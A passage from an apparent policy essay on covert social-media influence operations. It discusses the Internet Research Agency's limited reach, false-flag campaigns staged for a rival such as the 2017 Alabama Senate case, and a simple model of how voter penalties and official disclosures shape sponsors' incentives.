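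Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake American accounts on Twitter during the 2016 election, and such a campaign is hard to judge by votes. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite a study which found that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the agency's content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the agency also wanted to sow distrust, so it may not have failed completely. Americans spent years arguing about its work, and those arguments probably reached many more people than the posts did.

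A clumsy operation isn't necessarily trying to get caught. Cheap tools, underpaid contractors and posting quotas explain the poor quality of the nine operations in *Cheap Tricks* just as well. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a sponsor wanted discovery or just didn't bother to prevent it.

Officials don't need to know which it was, because the routine reports recommended earlier are appropriate in either case. Graphika and OpenAI already try to report how few people saw an operation's material, which leaves a sponsor who wants to cause alarm with less to gain.

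### Crude support staged for a rival

The formula also covers the trick mentioned earlier, in which a sponsor stages clumsy support for an opponent and waits for someone to find it. Even if the campaign persuades nobody, once it is exposed the opponent loses h·d, which is 0.4 points with the first row's numbers and 1.2 points with the second row's.

One documented case, which predates current AI tools, is Alabama's 2017 special election for the US Senate. The New York Times reported a year later that a group of Democratic-leaning technology experts had run a secret social media project, with a budget of about $100,000, against the Republican candidate, Roy Moore. In an internal report, the project's members described a "false flag" operation meant to suggest that a network of Russian bots was promoting Moore. During the campaign, news outlets had covered the Russian-looking accounts that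 followed him.

Moore lost to the Democrat, Doug Jones, by about 22,000 votes. The Times thought the project was probably too small to have a significant effect, and Moore also faced accusations of sexual misconduct with teenagers. Jones said he had known nothing about the project and called for an investigation. The story came out a year after the vote, so voters could not hold the project against Jones in that election.

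The penalty that discourages sponsors from secretly campaigning for their own side therefore also rewards them for faking a secret campaign for a rival. At a penalty of 3 points, a sponsor would avoid covertly helping its own side if the chance of exposure were above 25 percent, but it could expect to take 1.2 points from a rival by faking help for them. Both effects would disappear if voters didn't punish anyone, and both would grow if voters were encouraged to punish parties more harshly.

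Officials can make staged campaigns less effective, without weakening the deterrent against real ones, by telling voters what they know about the beneficiary's role, as recommended earlier. Suppose this reduces the share of voters who blame an innocent party from 40 to 10 percent, while 40 percent still blame a guilty one. With the 3-point penalty, staging support for a rival then gains a party only 0.3 points, while the deterrent against running its own hidden campaign stays at 1.2 points. But a guilty party can also claim that its opponents staged the campaign, and cases like Alabama make that claim easier to believe.
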